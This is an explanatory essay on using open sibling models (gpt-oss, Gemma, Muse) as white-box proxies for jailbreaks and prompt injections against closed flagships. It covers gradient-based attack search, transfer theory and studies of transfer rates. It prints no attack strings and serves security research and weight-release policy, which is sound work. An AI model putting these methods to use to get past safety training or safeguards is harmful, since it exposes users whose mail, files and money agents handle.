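# Open Sibling Models as White-Box Proxies for Attacking Closed Flagship Models

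## What an open sibling model gives an attacker

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer can keep the model on its own servers and offer access through an app or an API (a channel through which other software sends requests and receives replies), or publish the numbers that make up the model for anyone to download. Some companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, do both with different models. Here, a *flagship* is a developer's strongest model, offered only through an app or API. An *open sibling* is a downloadable model from the same developer that shares some of the flagship's data, architecture or training method.

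An attacker who wants the flagship to misbehave cannot look inside it, but they can look inside the sibling, build an attack there at leisure, and then try it on the flagship. The model used to build the attack is the *proxy* (many papers write "surrogate" or "source model"), and the model the attacker wants to affect is the *target*. Experiments are needed to determine whether siblings make good proxies, and whether they make better ones than any other open model.

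### Weights, tokens and refusals

A language model's tokenizer first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, each numbered in a fixed list. The list for gpt-oss, a pair of open models that OpenAI published in August 2025, has 201,088 entries. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each entry in the list comes next. The program picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process, producing the reply one token at a time.

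The computation consists of multiplications and additions with a very large set of fixed numbers, the *weights*. The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion of them. The way they are arranged is the model's *architecture*. Built In defines an "open-weight" model as one whose weights are public, though important details of how the company trained it may stay hidden.

Pretraining repeatedly adjusts a model's weights so that it gets better at predicting an enormous body of text. Post-training then uses examples and rewards to turn the text predictor into an assistant. This stage includes safety training, in which the developer rewards the model for refusing requests for harmful material. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the company's approach for gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered hazardous text, especially on biosecurity, out of the pretraining data, then used deliberative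 alignment, which trains a model to reason about a safety policy before it answers. Refusal is a learned tendency, stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and arithmetic. An attacker only needs to find an input that makes refusal improbable, because there is no separate safeguard to disable. An input built to make a model behave in a way its developer did not intend is called an *adversarial input*.

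Companies also use *outside safeguards*, protections that are not in the weights, such as classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, usage monitoring, and account bans. OpenAI warns developers who run gpt-oss themselves that they may need extra safeguards to match the protections around its own products. An attack that works on the bare weights therefore still has to get past the flagship's safeguards. A safeguard can itself be open, though, as with Shieldstral, a small safety classifier whose weights Mistral AI released in August 2026.

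### White-box and black-box access

Someone who has a model's weights has *white-box access*. They can run the model on any input, read its internal states, calculate how each part of the input affects the output, and change the weights. People who use a model through an app or API have *black-box access*, meaning they send text and read the reply. A few APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which is slightly closer to white-box access.

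OpenAI wrote that once gpt-oss was released, determined attackers could retrain it to stop refusing, and the company could neither add protections afterwards nor withdraw access. Its risk assessment of gpt-oss dealt with this misuse of the open model itself. The danger discussed here is to the closed model. An attacker who already has an open model that complies may still want the flagship, because it is more capable or because it runs inside somebody else's product with access to that person's mail and files.

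White-box access also gives an attacker privacy, because the developer can't see work done on a downloaded model. Every API request passes through the developer's monitoring, costs money and may get the account closed. Hardware limits who can benefit from this. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, while the open version of Muse Spark, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters and, by Meta's own account, needs two high-end desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes each. The calculations attackers care about generally need more memory than running the model does, so far more people can use a small sibling for them than a large one.

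### What the gradient adds

Suppose an attacker has an input *x* and has in mind a reply *y* that the developer trained the model not to give. The model assigns *y* some probability, written p(y | x) and read "the probability of *y* given *x*". For a plainly harmful request that probability is tiny, and the attacker wants to change *x* so that it grows. It is customary to restate such an aim as a quantity to make small, a *loss*:

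L(x) = −log p(y | x)

With natural logarithms, a reply that has one chance in a thousand gives a loss of about 6.9. One chance in ten gives 2.3, and certainty gives 0. Because the model produces the reply token by token, the probability of the whole reply is a product of many factors, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

L(x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

The *gradient* of the loss, written ∇L, is a list with one number for each component of the input. Each number gives the rate at which the loss rises when that component rises a little. For a small change δ of the input,

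L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x) · δ

where the dot means that one multiplies each component of the change by the matching number in the gradient and adds up the results. A single calculation of the gradient thus gives an estimate for every small change at once, and the attacker can rank the changes by how far each should lower the loss.

Suppose an attacker can alter a stretch of 20 tokens, and the model's vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, as gpt-oss's does. There are then about four million ways to change a single token. An attacker with black-box access can learn what a change does only by sending it in a request, which the developer can see. An attacker with the weights can compute one gradient on their own machine and get a rough ranking of all four million changes.

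The ranking is only rough because text is made of separate tokens. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the gradient estimates the effect of small changes to those numbers, but replacing one token with another is a jump. The approximation suits image inputs better because colour values vary almost continuously. A more serious limitation is that the attacker wants to lower the target's loss but can calculate only the proxy's gradient. The attack therefore depends on how far changes that lower the proxy's loss also lower the target's, which the calculation does not guarantee.

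### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Attackers use adversarial inputs for jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker and tries to get content that the model was trained to refuse. Any harm comes from what the user does with the answer. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read for a user, such as a web page or an email, and the user is the victim. Prompt injection is far more dangerous when the assistant can send messages or move money than when it can only chat.

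Developers train models to resist jailbreaks and prompt injections in somewhat different ways. Safety training addresses jailbreaks. To counter injected instructions, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank the system's instructions above the developer's, the developer's above the user's, and text returned by tools last. In OpenAI's tests, both gpt-oss models resisted a set of known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model from the same year, but they generally did worse than o4-mini when messages of different rank conflicted. (OpenAI also uses "prompt injection" for some attacks by the user against the system's instructions, a wider use of the term than the one here.) Evidence that jailbreaks transfer between two models is therefore poor evidence that injections do.

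### Counting successes

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that a stated judge or test counts as successful. *Transfer* is the success on one model of an attack built on another. Suppose an attacker builds 100 adversarial inputs on a proxy and 50 succeed there. The attacker sends those 50 to the target, and 10 succeed. The transfer rate is 20% of the 50 inputs sent, or 10% of the 100 built. Both figures are legitimate, so a reader who does not know which one a paper reports can be wrong by a factor of two. The sample is also small, and 10 successes in 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 33%.

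The number of tries also matters. If each try has a 5% chance of success and the attacker can make ten independent tries per request, the attack will succeed at least once on about 40% of requests. The same attack on the same model can therefore have a reported success rate of 5% or about 40%, depending on whether the rate is measured per try or per request.

Then there is the judge. A crude judge searches the reply for stock phrases of refusal and counts everything else as a success, including nonsense and polite evasion. A grading model with a written policy is stricter, and stricter still is a judge who asks whether the reply is accurate enough to be of use. Here is the invented case again, with three judges reading the same replies:

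| Judge counts a success when the reply… | Successes on the proxy, of 100 | Of those, successes on the target | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains no stock refusal | 80 | 28 | 35% |
| breaks a written content policy | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| is also accurate and usable | 20 | 2 | 10% |

The choice of judge changes both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction, so no simple correction converts one column into another. OpenAI's jailbreak tests of gpt-oss belong in the middle row because other language models graded the replies and the score was the share that did not break the relevant policy.

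Tests for prompt injection can be more mechanical, since one can check whether the model did what the hidden instruction asked. In August 2026, Meta published results for its open model Muse Glimmer and two open competitors in the model card *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*. On a test that Meta lists as Siren AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time against Muse Glimmer, 25.6% against Google's Gemma 4 and 40.3% against Alibaba's Qwen3.6. Meta also reports a usefulness score for each model, which matters because a model that never does anything would resist every injection. These attack success rates are for the open models themselves and don't measure whether attacks transfer to closed models.

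### Which open models have closed siblings

Related models may share a developer, starting weights, architecture, tokenizer, training data or training method, but sharing one of these doesn't mean they share the others. I list the main pairs below as of October 2026, with what their developers have disclosed.

OpenAI has given the most detail about what its open and closed models share. The gpt-oss tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini, so it should split ordinary text into mostly the same tokens. OpenAI also reused GPT-4o's filters to remove dangerous material from the pretraining data. It trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning (training by reward) similar to o3's, and says this gave the models a personality like that of the models in ChatGPT. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes the post-training process as a whole as similar to o4-mini's. OpenAI does not claim that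 the open and closed models share starting weights, and it describes the pretraining data only broadly, as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. The overlap with the closed models' data is unknown. These closed models date from 2024 and 2025 and OpenAI has since replaced them, so an attacker today would be targeting models less closely related to gpt-oss.

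Google's statement about Gemma 4 is much less specific. According to Google's *Gemma 4* announcement, the open family comes from the same "research and technology" as the closed Gemini 3. That could describe models with shared data and nearly the same architecture, or two separate projects at the same company. Google doesn't mention any shared weights, data or tokenizer in the announcement.

Meta declares the closest tie between an open model and its closed sibling. Its model card describes Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, as distilled from Muse Spark. *Distillation* means training one model on another's outputs so that it comes to resemble the other. Methods range from imitating finished replies to matching the teacher's probabilities token by token, and Meta does not specify which it used. When Muse Glimmer appeared, Muse Spark was available only through Meta's API, so the two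 were a clear example of an open model with a closed sibling.

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced a closed series stronger than Muse Spark on 12 October 2026. Three days later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of weights for Muse Spark, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2. Meta gave the open release additional safety post-training and has not said how much this changed it from the version it serves. An attacker targeting the hosted Muse Spark 1.2 may therefore have weights close to those of the target. It is unclear how closely the open model is related to Muse Wonder. Meta calls Wonder the next step on its "scaling ladder", which suggests a common recipe, but Mark Zuckerberg, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Muse Wonder* (2026), called it "a much larger and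 more advanced class of models".

The remaining two developers are harder to classify. Mistral published the weights of Mistral Small 3.1 in March 2025, but two months later it released Mistral Medium 3 as a commercial model without public weights. Its large model of December 2025 was open again, so its open model is not always the weaker one. Alibaba has released most of its Qwen models openly but offers the very large Qwen3-Max only through an API. For both developers, an outsider can infer from the names that the models have the same maker and are of roughly the same generation, but not that they share data or starting weights.

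| Developer | Open model | Closed counterpart | Stated as shared | Undisclosed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4o, o4-mini, o3 | Most of the tokenizer; data filters; similar post-training | Overlap of pretraining data; any link to later flagships |
| Google | Gemma 4 | Gemini 3 | "Research and technology" | Data, weights, architecture, tokenizer |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark (open version since October 2026) | Glimmer distilled from Spark | Method of distillation |
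| Meta | Muse Spark Open | Muse Wonder | A place on one "scaling ladder" | Data, weights, architecture |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 3.1 | Mistral Medium 3 | Maker | Data, weights, method |
| Alibaba | Most Qwen models | Qwen3-Max | Maker and series name | Data, weights |

Models from different companies can also resemble each other. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, calls the design of Meta's Muse Glimmer "Gemma-like". Judged by architecture alone, Muse Glimmer may be as similar to Google's open models as to any other Meta model, so a study that groups models by company will sometimes group them wrongly.

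### The worry as four claims

The fear that open sibling models endanger closed flagships rests on four successive claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the next.

1. An attacker can break the open model.
2. Attacks built on the open model also work on the closed one.
3. They work more often because the two models are related.
4. This gives the attacker something they could not already get.

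The easiest claim to believe is that an attacker can break the open model, since anyone with the weights can search with gradients for as long as they like. OpenAI found that gpt-oss resists known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, but this does little to settle the question, because a fixed list of old attacks is a much weaker test than a search aimed at this particular model.

Testing whether attacks transfer requires running them on the closed model as deployed, including any safeguards outside the model itself. It also requires a baseline. If the closed model would have answered 4 of 50 test requests without an attack, then 10 successes overstate what the attack contributed.

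The *relatedness effect* is the extra transfer from a related proxy compared with an equally capable unrelated one. Measuring it requires testing both proxies, and the unrelated one is easy to leave out. If 10 of 50 attacks succeed using the sibling and 6 of 50 succeed using an unrelated open model of the same ability, the effect is 8 percentage points. With samples of that size, the gap could well be due to chance, and a study would need somewhat more than 300 attacks per proxy to detect it reliably. If the sibling is also the more capable model, its advantage as a proxy may have nothing to do with being related to the target.

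The decision to publish or withhold weights should depend on the claim about what the attacker gains, which can fail even if the other three hold. Anyone with an account can attack the flagship directly. Attackers can also use unrelated open models as proxies, and Andy Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that attacks built on such models worked on several closed ones. Suppose direct attempts alone break the target on 15 of the 50 requests. If the sibling's 10 successes are all among those 15, it has added no new successes, though the attacker may have needed fewer conspicuous queries. If 4 of the 10 are on other requests, it has added 4.

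## Theories of why an attack on one model works on another

Researchers first studied attack transfer in image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories, and most of the theory comes from that work. The attacker changes a picture's pixels slightly, so that it looks the same to a person but the classifier mislabels it. The altered picture often misleads other classifiers too, including some the attacker knows nothing about.

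### Early results with image classifiers

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested attacks on classifiers of handwritten digits. They split the training pictures into five separate sets and trained one classifier of each kind on each set. At least 49% of attacks transferred between neural networks trained on different sets, and more than 94% transferred between versions of logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. Transfer between different kinds of classifier was uneven. A decision tree mislabelled 87% of the pictures altered to fool logistic regression, while the neural network never mislabelled more than about 38% of the pictures altered to fool other kinds. They also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They used 800 queries to train an imitation, built attacks on it, and misled Amazon's classifier on 96% of inputs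 and Google's on 89%.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that the attackers in experiments like these had controlled the target's training data. They instead used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and five public networks that other people had trained. They altered 100 photographs that all five networks labelled correctly, trying to fool one network at a time. The other four then labelled only 5% to 39% of the altered photographs correctly. When the attacker wanted one particular wrong label, at most 4% of attacks made another network give that label. Building the attack against four networks at once raised this to between 11% and 46% on the fifth.

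Jailbreaks and prompt injections resemble the harder case, targeted attacks, because the attacker needs a particular kind of reply or action, not just any wrong output. The high transfer rates from the early image work are therefore a poor guide to what someone attacking a language model should expect.

Three of the five networks in Liu's experiment were ResNets, which share a design and differ in depth, so the experiment was also an early test of whether related networks make better proxies. ResNet-50 correctly classified 17% of the photographs altered to fool VGG-16, an unrelated network, and 18% and 21% of those altered to fool its two ResNet relatives. With 100 photographs these differences mean little, but there is no sign that a relative made a better proxy.

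### Shared directions and shared features

A digit image of 784 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and altering the image moves that point in some direction. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted the directions that mislead a classifier. For one pair of networks, they found an average of 44 directions, at right angles to one another, that misled the proxy, and about 25 of these also misled the target. Random mixtures of the directions misled the proxy 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. The count depends heavily on the networks, and the averages were 15 and 2 for a pair of convolutional networks, which are designed for images.

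They also measured the distance to the models' decision boundaries, the surfaces where a classifier's label changes. Along the direction of attack, the proxy's boundary was on average 1.64 units from the original picture, and the target's boundary was 0.32 units from the proxy's. An attacker who changes the picture a little more than is needed to fool the proxy will therefore usually fool the target too.

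Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation for why two separately trained classifiers should put their boundaries in nearly the same place. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they argued that the data contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label very well but that people don't notice and small changes can destroy. A classifier trained for accuracy will use such a pattern if it helps, and another trained on similar data is likely to use it too, so an attack that disturbs the pattern misleads both. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) later linked these patterns to features that people do recognise, and used the link to build targeted attacks that transferred well.

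For language models, the same idea would mean that safety training leaves a model relying on surface cues that usually go with harmful requests. Two models trained on similar examples could rely on the same cues, so a harmful request without them could get past both. The image experiments do not test this analogy.

Tramèr and his co-authors also built a case in which attacks do not transfer. They trained a linear classifier, which weighs each pixel separately, and a quadratic one, which can also weigh pairs of pixels. On ordinary images of digits, more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels so that the pair identified the digit perfectly, a pattern only the quadratic classifier could use. Both classifiers remained easy to attack, but the attacks that worked on one no longer worked on the other. Training two models on the same data therefore does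 not guarantee transfer, because they can learn different patterns from it. Nobody can list in advance the patterns a large language model relies on, so the shared-features account is much better at explaining a transfer afterwards than at predicting one.

### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how much an attack built on one model should hurt another. They worked with classifiers, where the loss L is low when the model gives the right label, so the attacker wants to raise it. For a small change δ to the input, the target's loss rises by about ∇L_T · δ, where T marks the target. The attacker cannot compute ∇L_T, so they take the best available step of length ε on the proxy P, which runs along the proxy's gradient:

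δ = ε ∇L_P / |∇L_P|

The bars denote the length of a gradient, and dividing by it makes the step exactly ε long. Substituting this step into the expression for the target gives

rise in L_T ≈ ε (∇L_P · ∇L_T) / |∇L_P| = ε |∇L_T| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The second equality holds because the dot product of two lists of numbers equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. When it is negative, a step that hurts the proxy helps the target.

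Suppose the target's gradient has length 2 and the step has length 1. For a jailbreak the signs are reversed, because the attacker wants to lower the loss of a forbidden reply, but the size of the change is the same. The last column below assumes the target initially gives the reply a probability of 0.1%.

| Cosine between gradients | Change in the target's loss | Share of the white-box effect | Probability of the reply after one step |
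|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 10% | 0.12% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 60% | 0.33% |
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 0.74% |

A proxy whose gradient has a cosine similarity of 1 with the target's is as useful to an attacker as the target's own weights, at least for one small step. In practice, attackers take many steps and recompute the gradient after each, so the effects of differences in cosine similarity accumulate.

The formula separates the alignment between the two models' gradients from the length of the target's gradient. If the developer has made the target robust, so that its gradient has length 1, a perfectly aligned proxy achieves a change of 1. A proxy with a cosine of only 0.6 achieves a larger change against the weaker target in the table. A high success rate against a flagship may therefore be due more to the flagship's weakness than to the proxy's quality. Comparing two proxies on the same target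 avoids this problem because the length of the target's gradient cancels. If a sibling had a cosine of 0.6 and an unrelated model 0.1, a step of the same size would have six times the effect on the target when computed on the sibling.

Demontis's group tested the formula on handwritten eights and nines and on Android malware. In the digit experiments, they trained the targets and the proxies on separate sets of 5,900 images. Attacks made on proxies whose gradients aligned better with the target's came closer to the damage of a white-box attack. The proxies remained about as effective when trained on only a fifth of their images. Altered inputs also transferred better from smoother proxies, whose training had limited their complexity. A complex model's loss is bumpy, so an attacker can get stuck in a dip that exists only in that model. The open model that most resembles the flagship may therefore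 not be the most useful one for an attacker.

There is evidence that the formula doesn't fully explain transfer. Liu and colleagues compared gradients on ImageNet and found them almost at right angles between all pairs of networks, yet most untargeted attacks transferred. This is probably partly because the attacks changed colour values by about 23 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too far for a calculation about small steps. The networks' decision boundaries still lined up over that distance. The gradients may also have been more aligned than "almost at right angles" suggests. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, which is about 0.003 for a colour picture 224 pixels square. A cosine of 0.03 would therefore look like zero in a table but be ten times the typical value for random directions.

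The formula implies that a transferred attack can match a white-box attack but never beat it. Demontis and colleagues nevertheless found cases where transferred attacks did better at corrupting a model's training data, which they attributed to smoother proxies leading the search to better solutions. The formula is also of little use to an outsider choosing a proxy, because computing the cosine requires the flagship's gradient. The developer has the weights of both models and could compute the cosine before publishing the sibling.

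### Which shared part would align a sibling with its flagship

The case is strongest for models that share starting weights. Their gradients begin with a cosine of 1 at every input, and later training moves them apart. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model further on three different datasets and saved versions along the way, which gave them 13 related models. For any two of these, the internal states produced by the same text had an average cosine above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. These cosines are between internal states, not gradients, and the additional training lasted at most 800 steps. A flagship and a sibling that separated early and then trained differently for months could be much further apart. Among current pairs, the open and hosted versions of Muse Spark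 1.2 are the most likely to share starting weights.

Shared pretraining data is a weaker reason to expect siblings to be better proxies. In the digit experiments, attacks transferred between models trained on the same kind of data, even when their training sets had no images in common. Gupta and colleagues remark that all modern models learn from some approximation of the whole internet. If so, much of the alignment that comes from data would also exist between a flagship and a competitor's open model.

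A shared tokenizer helps the target receive the same tokens that worked on the proxy. An attacker optimises a sequence of tokens but sends the target a string of characters, which the target's own tokenizer splits again. If the two tokenizers differ, the target may receive a different sequence. Because of their shared tokenizer, attacks built on gpt-oss should reach GPT-4o mostly intact, though the two models may still respond differently. A shared token list also makes the two models' gradients comparable, since both then have one number for each token in the same list at each position.

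Refusal training is the most interesting candidate because it creates the behaviour that a jailbreak has to defeat. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) examined four open chat models. For each kind of jailbreak, they measured the average change in a model's internal state when the jailbreak was added to a harmful request. They then subtracted the average change for one kind while the model processed successful jailbreaks of other kinds. Between 0% and 14% of those jailbreaks still worked, depending on the model and the change subtracted, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random change of the same size. The effect held even for gibberish strings found by gradient search. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks also weakened the internal signal that marks a request as harmful, though the jailbreaks that weakened it more were not clearly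 more effective.

Different jailbreaks seem to act on much the same mechanism within a model. If two models learned to refuse from the same examples and rewards, that mechanism might have the same weakness in both. Ball's group compared jailbreaks only within each model, so the idea that models share a weakness is conjecture.

### Why text is harder than images

An attacker perturbing an image can make the perturbation slightly larger to allow for the gap between the proxy's decision boundary and the target's. Text is discrete and can't be adjusted this way, so an attacker who wants extra margin has to find a different string.

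There are also about 10¹⁰⁶ possible sequences of 20 tokens from gpt-oss's vocabulary. A search that stops at the first string to break the proxy may well have found one that exploits a quirk of the proxy's weights, which is a form of *overfitting*. The same can happen with images. In one plane through the space of images, Liu and colleagues found a small hole in the region that VGG-16 classified correctly. The other four networks had no such hole, so an attack that lands in it has no reason to transfer. Building an attack on several models at once, as they did, reduces overfitting because a quirk of one model is unlikely to recur in the others.

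*Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies the search objective as another source of overfitting. Broadly, its method stops penalising an attack for details of the reply unrelated to whether the model complies. With the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the proxy, mean success over seven other models rose from 18.4% to 50.3%. An automated classifier judged the replies to 200 harmful questions, and the group ran each experiment three times.

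It is less clear that the method works by reducing overfitting. Success on the proxy also rose, from 31.5% to 85.2%. Mean success on the targets was 58% of the proxy figure before the change and 59% after it, as one would expect if the attack had simply become stronger on all the models. Results with the older Llama-2-7B-Chat as the proxy fit the overfitting explanation better. Success on that proxy rose from 50.8% to 77.8% and mean success on the targets from 20.5% to 49.9%, so the ratio of target to proxy success rose from 40% to 64%.

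The averages also hide large differences between targets. Attacks built on Llama 3 by the new method worked on 88% of requests to Alibaba's Qwen2, 13.5% of requests to a 2023 version of GPT-4, and only 21% of requests to Llama 2, which Meta made, like Llama 3. How hard a target is to attack evidently mattered more here than who made it. Attacks built on Llama 2 worked on only 5% of requests to Llama 3. Gradient alignment alone cannot explain the gap between the two directions, because the angle between two models' gradients is the same whichever model is the proxy. The difference has to come from the targets' own vulnerability or from the search for attacks.

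Overfitting also suggests that relatedness should matter most for attacks that rely on quirks of the proxy's weights. Such an attack can work on another model only if that model shares the quirk, as a flagship trained from the same starting weights might. An attack that relies on something common to all chat models does not need a sibling. If this is right, improving the search should shrink the relatedness effect, so a large effect measured with a crude search may not hold for a good one.

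### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internal states

Researchers have had trouble transferring image jailbreaks between models that read both pictures and text, even though image attacks transfer between classifiers and text attacks transfer between chat models. To explain this, Gupta and colleagues proposed that attacks on the input can transfer, but attacks on a model's internal representation, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, transfer only if the two models' representations line up.

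One proof uses two networks that give the same output for every input but arrange their internal numbers differently. In a simplified version, network A turns an input into the pair (3, 1) and outputs the first number, while network B turns the same input into (1, 3) and outputs the second. Both output 3. Any change to the input affects both outputs equally, so input attacks transfer perfectly. But if an attacker adds 1 to the first internal number in each network, A's output becomes 4 and B's stays at 3, so the attack does not transfer.

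If network A's representation has H numbers and network B's is a random rotation of it, the best attack on A's representation is as likely to push B the wrong way as the right way, so its average effect on B is zero. Its typical strength on B is 1/√H of its strength on A, or about 1.6% when H is 4,096.

The experiments mostly agreed. The group trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture and data, differing only in random seed. Attacks on the pixels transferred between them, but attacks on internal layers rarely did. This bears directly on siblings, because a shared design, data and training method did not line up the representations, while shared starting weights did. Among the 13 versions of Llama 3, attacks on internal states transferred consistently, often with the same success as on the model they were built on.

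An outsider can send a flagship only inputs, but the half of the argument about internal states still applies to them if the flagship accepts images. In many models, a separate component converts a picture into internal numbers for the language model, and Gupta's group argues that an image attack on such a model behaves like an attack on its internal states. Their explanation covers only models with such a component. They also acknowledge that their proof is a simplification, that real networks differ by more than a rotation, and that their attacks on language models' internal states gave unstable results.

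For text, the argument shows that transfer is possible but not how often it occurs. It derives perfect transfer by assuming that two models respond identically to every input, which a flagship and its sibling do not, especially if the flagship has had more safety training. When the group built text attacks on pairs of open models and tried them on 14 others, the same attack could succeed on every request to one model and none to another. Transfer was somewhat stronger where the models shared an underlying language model. Liu's targeted image attacks, which acted on the input and almost never transferred from a single network, are harder for the theory to explain.

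Gupta and colleagues also cite work suggesting that models' representations become more alike as the models grow. If that continues, attacks on representations would start to transfer between different companies' models as well, and an unrelated open model could be nearly as good a proxy as a sibling.

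## Comparisons of attack transfer within and between model families

If models from different companies are becoming more alike, an attack should transfer to an unrelated model about as well as to a related one. Several groups have tested this directly by trying the same attacks on both, using different kinds of models and attacks, and the attacks usually worked better on related models. The reason is less clear, because in the experiment closest to the case of open siblings, the related models were probably also easier to attack in general.

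### Injections built on a small Qwen model

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, built prompt injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and tested them on seven other models. They used AgentDojo, a simulated environment where a model acts as an assistant with tools for email, banking, travel booking or workplace chat. An attack succeeds if the assistant takes the action the attacker wanted. A program checks this by inspecting the simulated mailbox or bank account afterwards, which avoids the problem of lenient judges.

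The group built injections with two methods. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the model's gradient to pick replacement tokens and tends to produce gibberish. TAP (tree of attacks with pruning) doesn't need the model's weights. One language model writes candidate injections in ordinary prose, another scores the target's responses, and the search continues from the best candidates. Each method has a single-task version, which tailors an injection to one situation, and a universal version, which looks for wording that works in many. Across 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, GCG succeeded on Qwen3-4B in 23.0% of single-task attempts and 24.1% of universal attempts, while TAP succeeded in 44.6% and 45.2%.

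The seven-model transfer test used only GCG. Hofer and colleagues chose 20 of the 80 combinations, only from those where an injection had worked on Qwen3-4B, and sent the injections unchanged to the other models. They ran four separately built injections per combination six times each, for up to 480 runs per target.

| Target | Weights | Single-task success | Share of source rate | Universal success | Share of source rate |
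|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | Open | 61.3% | 100% | 47.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | 24.7% | 40% | 36.0% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | Open | 24.4% | 40% | 29.6% | 62% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Open | 21.7% | 35% | 22.3% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 1.9% | 3% | 7.7% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | below 2% | below 4% | below 2% | below 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Closed | below 2% | below 4% | below 2% | below 5% |
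| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | below 2% | below 4% | below 2% | below 5% |

Model size explains little of the drop within the Qwen family. Qwen3-235B has nearly 60 times as many parameters as the source, yet the single-task injections worked on it almost exactly as often as on Qwen3-32B. On three of the four closed models, fewer than 2% of attempts succeeded. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the barrier to transfer depends on model family as well as size.

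Universal injections kept more of their success than single-task ones when transferred, both to the larger Qwen models and to Gemini. This is consistent with single-task injections overfitting, since an injection that must work in many situations cannot depend on the details of one. Overfitting should also make the relatedness of the models matter less for universal injections, but the evidence for this is mixed. Single-task injections worked 13 times as often on Qwen3-32B as on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and universal ones only about 5 times as often, but the gap was 28 percentage points for universal injections and 23 for single-task ones. The universal figures also come from only four optimisation runs, so one unusually good injection could account for much of the result on Gemini.

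The shares in the table could be too low or too high. Choosing combinations because an attack had worked on Qwen3-4B favours that model, whose single-task rate is 61.3% on the chosen cases and 23.0% on all 80. If the same runs were used both to choose the cases and to compute the source rate, some of those successes were luck, and the true shares retained by other models are higher. However, Qwen3-4B followed plain, unoptimised instructions from the attacker about 25% of the time in the chat tasks and 20% in the banking tasks. Hofer and colleagues give no such baseline for the larger Qwen models. If those models also sometimes follow plain instructions, part of their 22% to 36% is not transfer.

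Building injections on Google's Gemma and trying them on Gemini would have been the most useful test of open siblings as proxies. The group attacked Gemma3-4B with GCG, but used only the injections from Qwen3-4B in the seven-model comparison, and left out Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's closed model. The table therefore has no pair of an open sibling and its closed flagship. All the related targets are open, and the 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash is for injections from an unrelated proxy.

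Having the weights helped less than one might expect. When the group replaced gradient-based suggestions with random ones, injections succeeded on Qwen3-4B about 33% of the time in two of the four domains, compared with about 25% using the gradient. TAP, which doesn't need the weights, did nearly twice as well as GCG, but the group did not test whether TAP's injections transfer.

### Image jailbreaks between near-copies

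An earlier study, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), suggested that attacks transfer only between very closely related models. It used more than 40 open models that accept both images and text. The researchers optimised an image so that a model would answer a harmful request given with the image. Claude 3 Opus then scored how harmful and useful the answers were.

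An adversarial image always jailbroke the model it was optimized against, even on requests not used in the optimization. It had almost no effect on other models, including those that shared the attacked model's language model or image-processing component. An image optimized against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but failed on every model outside the group. This failure was surprising because ensembles had helped Liu and colleagues attack image classifiers.

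Schaeffer's group then looked for transfer between models that were much more alike:

- Four models started from identical weights, and three of them trained on everything the first had seen plus additional data. A picture built on the first raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first.
- They attacked a model after one pass through its training data and tried the picture on later versions of the same model. After three passes the score was about 40%, against about 30% with no attack.
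- Two models started from identical weights, but one trained in a single stage and the other in two, beginning with only the part that connects pictures to the language model. The attack did not transfer from the first to the second.

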